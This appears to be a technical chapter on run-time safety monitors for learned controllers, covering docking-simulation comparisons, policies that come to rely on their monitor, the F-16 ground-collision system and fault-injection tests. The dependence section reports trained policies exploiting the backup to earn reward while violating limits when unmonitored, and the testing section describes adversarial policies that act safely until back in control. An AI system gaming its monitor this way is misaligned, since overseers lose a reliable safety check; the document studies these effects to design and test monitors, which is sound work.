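*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) simulates one spacecraft approaching another from almost 10 km away. The approaching spacecraft may not exceed 10 m/s in any direction. It must also obey a speed limit that is 0.2 m/s at the target and rises by about 0.4 m/s for every 100 m of distance. The primary controller is an aggressive linear controller that ignores these limits, not a learned policy.

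The researchers compared switching with filtering. They built each in two versions, one with a stored boundary and one that simulated the backup during flight. All four kept the spacecraft within its limits.

| Method | Relative computing time | Behaviour near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, stored boundary | 1 | Held the spacecraft at the limit |
| Filtering, stored boundary | 3.25 | Intervened early and never touched the limit |
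| Switching, simulated backup | 11.3 | Chattered |
| Filtering, simulated backup | 13.3 | Looked the same as the other filter |

The computing times are averages over 100 simulations, but the behaviour is shown for one run of each method, all starting from the same state. Dunlap and colleagues do not count the switches or measure fuel use, so the results don't show how harmful the chattering was.

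The two switching methods also used different backup controllers. The backup used with the stored boundary only held the spacecraft at the speed limit, while the one used with simulation steered it toward a parking orbit around the target, which conflicts with docking. The chattering may therefore come from the choice of backup rather than from the simulation.

This problem also leaves out the hardest part of monitoring, which is recognising a state that is safe at that moment but no longer recoverable, like the wheeled robot moving at 2 m/s only 0.8 m from the wall. Dunlap and colleagues show that, with their settings, every state within the speed limits is recoverable, so the monitor never faced such a state. The comparison is therefore more useful for its computing times than as evidence of safety.

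### When a policy depends on its monitor

Training a policy with the monitor on can teach it to rely on the backup. Suppose the wheeled robot starts at rest 3 m from a wall and earns a reward for reaching it quickly without a collision. If the policy always accelerates at 1 m/s², the robot reaches 2 m/s after two seconds, and the backup then stops it in one more second. Ignoring the margin for the control period, this is the fastest way to stop at the wall, so the policy earns the highest reward without learning to brake. With the monitor off, the robot would hit the wall at 2.4 m/s.

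Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, looked for this effect in 880 trained policies. They used two learning algorithms and several ways of including the monitor in training, on a pendulum and two versions of the docking task. They trained each combination with ten random seeds, then tested every policy 100 times with the monitor on and off. They call a policy dependent if its reward and success fall significantly when the monitor is off.

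Policies came to depend on the monitor in some cases but not others. In two-dimensional docking with a monitor that simulated the backup, policies trained without a penalty for interventions succeeded in 92% of runs with the monitor and 34% without it. With a small penalty for each intervention, success fell less, from 73% to 46%. In three dimensions, policies trained with the penalty did equally well with or without the monitor. Results also varied with the random seed, so testing a single trained policy is weak evidence about a training method.

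The next table gives results for two-dimensional docking with a stored boundary and PPO, one of the learning algorithms. Each number is an average over 1,000 runs.

| Training method | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off | Interventions per run, monitor on | Violations per run, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
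| Monitor, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Monitor, with its corrections recorded as the policy's own actions | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

A test of whether a policy depends on its monitor has to compare violations as well as success. The policies trained with a monitor and no penalty docked almost as often with the monitor off as with it on. But they broke the speed limits in about two thirds of their steps when it was off, about the same share of steps in which it intervened when it was on.

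The last row has few violations only because the runs without a monitor ended after about 18 steps, nearly all of them in violation. The poor result agrees with the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues, where training on the backup's replacement actions also failed.

Hamilton and colleagues found that penalising violations without a monitor was the most reliable training method overall. Where training has to be safe, as on a real robot, they recommend using a monitor and penalising the policy whenever the monitor intervenes. They tested only in simulation and did not vary the size of the penalty.

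*Learning When to Act* reports a benefit from training with a monitor. The aim was to send commands less often, but when the researchers disabled the monitor and its penalty, the average time between commands fell by 21% to 46% on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor. Because they removed both together, the experiment can't show which one helped or whether the policies had become dependent on the monitor.

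To test for dependence, engineers should stop all learning and run the same policy from the same starting states in two ways:

1. With the monitor on, record success, violations and interventions.
2. With the monitor recording its decisions but unable to act, record success, violations and the interventions it would have made.

The second test should be run in simulation, or on a robot facing a soft obstacle. Both tests should cover several independently trained policies. Identical starting states matter because Hamilton and colleagues found published comparisons in which only the "safe" method was given easier starting states. When they corrected this and similar inconsistencies, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

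A dependent policy doesn't invalidate the Simplex proof, but 242 interventions per run give the backup far more chances to fail than one.

### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014, is the best-documented field example of a switching safety system. It overrides human pilots rather than learned policies and, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), contains no machine learning itself.

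Auto GCAS works like a run-time check. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether a collision is imminent. If so, the system waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

The late trigger is deliberate. The designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", in that order. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would disrupt their missions and lose their trust. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains that avoiding nuisance warnings therefore ranks above recovering the aircraft. The designers used a pilot-activated recovery system to help develop their nuisance criteria. According to Edwards Air Force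 Base, flight testers later adjusted the predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude buffers to extend protection and reduce nuisances.

Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, give a measurable definition of a recovery that isn't a nuisance. It must be "timely and aggressive". Timely means that the aircraft comes as close to the ground as the safety buffer allows, but no closer:

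$$\min_t\,\bigl[z_{\text{aircraft}}(t)-z_{\text{terrain}}(t)\bigr]=z_{\text{buffer}}.$$

A manoeuvre is aggressive if at least one control stays at its limit until the closest point. With any gentler manoeuvre, the pilot might reasonably feel there had been time to recover by hand.

The same test works for the wheeled robot. If the buffer is 2 cm and the robot stops 15 cm from the wall after full braking, the takeover came 13 cm too early. Engineers can calculate this from the log without guessing what the policy would have done. But the exact definition makes no allowance for uncertainty about the brakes or sensors, so a real robot should switch earlier than it requires, by at least the margin its designers chose.

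Altunkaya and Özkol tested their own design on 850 simulated F-16 dives from random starting states. The design avoided the ground without nuisance activations in 849 of them. One failure in 850 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. The method has a mathematical safety argument, so the failed run presumably involved something the argument did not cover.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of its Israeli division gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). In some of these cases the pilot was unconscious, which leaves little doubt that the system was decisive. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of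 fatal flights into the ground. The number of saves can't confirm that estimate because it leaves out failed recoveries and nuisance activations.

Auto GCAS has also failed along with the aircraft it was protecting. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) reports that an F-16 crashed after partly losing electrical power. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the fault began 11 seconds after take-off, and in less than 30 seconds the aircraft had lost essential systems, including its inertial navigation and Auto GCAS. *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2024) describes another F-16 that crashed off South Korea in December 2023, after its navigation system and the backup failed in bad weather. Auto GCAS needs precise navigation data, so a fault like this can affect both the pilot and the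 safety system.

Much of this experience carries over to learned policies, because the monitor and backup do not depend on who or what issues the commands. A fixed recovery manoeuvre can work in service for years. Limits on unnecessary switches to the backup need to be part of the design from the start. If the layers share a power supply or sensor, its failure can disable all of them at once.

Auto GCAS's record of saves does not carry over as easily to learned policies. Pilots normally try to avoid the ground, so Auto GCAS rarely has to act. A learned policy may push against the boundary constantly, especially if it was trained to rely on a monitor. A pilot can also keep flying without Auto GCAS and take over sensibly after a recovery, while an unverified policy may be unable to do either. Pilots can override Auto GCAS, but a robot's designers must not give the policy that ability.

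Closer evidence may come from the US Air Force's modified F-16s, which AI agents can fly. Piloted flights and autonomy tests of these aircraft began recently (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). The US Navy is preparing to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers (Aviation Week, *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*).

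### Injecting faults

Ordinary operation rarely tests a monitor properly. If the wheeled robot starts each run at 1 m/s and at a random distance of up to 5 m from the wall, only 2% of runs start in the 10 cm band around the switching boundary. Engineers should instead choose starting states near both the switching boundary and the return boundary. At 1 m/s the switching boundary is at 0.4075 m, so useful starts would be every centimetre from 0.38 to 0.44 m, with similar sets at other speeds.

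In every control period, the log should record:

- the measured state and the time of the measurement
- the policy's proposed command and the monitor's decision
- which controller the monitor selected
- which command reached the motors, when, and from which controller
- the robot's true position and speed, from an independent system such as an overhead camera

A sensor fault that causes an error in the monitor also corrupts the test record, unless the test includes a measurement independent of the monitor's sensors. All timestamps should come from one clock, or a delay of one period may go unnoticed.

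The log is much easier to read if it also includes $h=d-v^2/4$, the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. This gap should never be negative and should stay constant while the backup brakes.

The first test replaces the learned policy with one that always accelerates towards the wall. If the robot starts 0.41 m from the wall at 1 m/s, as in the earlier table of broken assumptions, $h$ should fall from 16 cm to 2.5 mm before the backup takes over, then stay constant. Other adversarial policies should issue safe commands until they regain control and then accelerate, or change their commands every period to provoke chattering.

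Engineers can then add one fault at a time to the same run. The table describes a monitor with no extra margins, so several of these faults cause a collision. In a system designed to tolerate a fault, $h$ should stay above zero up to the stated limit.

| Injected fault | What appears in the log |
|---|---|
| The backup starts one period late | The monitor has selected the backup, but the policy's command still reaches the motors for 0.1 s; $h$ falls to −17 cm |
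| The brakes manage only 1.5 m/s² | The command is −2 m/s² but the speed falls more slowly; $h$ keeps falling during braking |
| The distance sensor reads 5 cm too much | The robot's own $h$ looks normal, but the camera's is 5 cm lower; the speed drops suddenly to zero at a reading of 5 cm |
| The distance reading freezes | The distance stays the same from period to period while the speed is not zero |
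| The policy misses its deadline | No new command arrives; the monitor should record a timeout and select the backup |
| The backup crashes during the handover | The monitor has selected the backup, but no command from it reaches the motors |
| Both controllers send commands during a switch | The motors receive commands from two sources in one period |
| An old command survives the return | The policy's first command is based on a measurement from before the takeover |
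| The return condition is too weak | The selected controller alternates every few periods; switches per minute rise |

Freezing a sensor also tests how quickly the input check works. Suppose the robot is holding 1 m/s when the reading freezes at 0.60 m. If the backup takes over within three periods, the robot is at least 0.30 m from the wall and needs 0.25 m to stop. After a fourth period, it no longer has room to stop. The test should therefore measure the time from the start of the fault to the first braking command, not just whether the check detected the fault.

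Engineers should time handover faults exactly, since a backup that fails while the policy is in control has no immediate effect. They should inject faults in the period when the monitor switches, in the next period, and again during the return to the policy. SOTER's compiler can generate a version of the program for systematic testing, in which a special scheduler works through the orders in which the program's parts can run. This can find a rare order of events that thousands of ordinary runs would miss. The F-16 power failure suggests also testing what happens when everything on a shared circuit loses power.

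The first hardware tests should use a virtual wall, defined only in software, half a metre in front of a padded real one. In the late-backup test, the robot would overrun the virtual wall by 17 cm without damaging anything.

Engineers can test faults in combination after testing each one separately. A late backup and weak brakes might each stay within the margin but together exceed it. If the safety proof accounts for both at once, as in the calculation that raised the robot's required gap to 0.80 m, the test should include both at their limits.

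After retraining the policy, engineers have to repeat the dependence test and remeasure task success, unnecessary switches and time under the backup. They don't have to repeat the tests with hostile policies, because those tests didn't use the learned policy.
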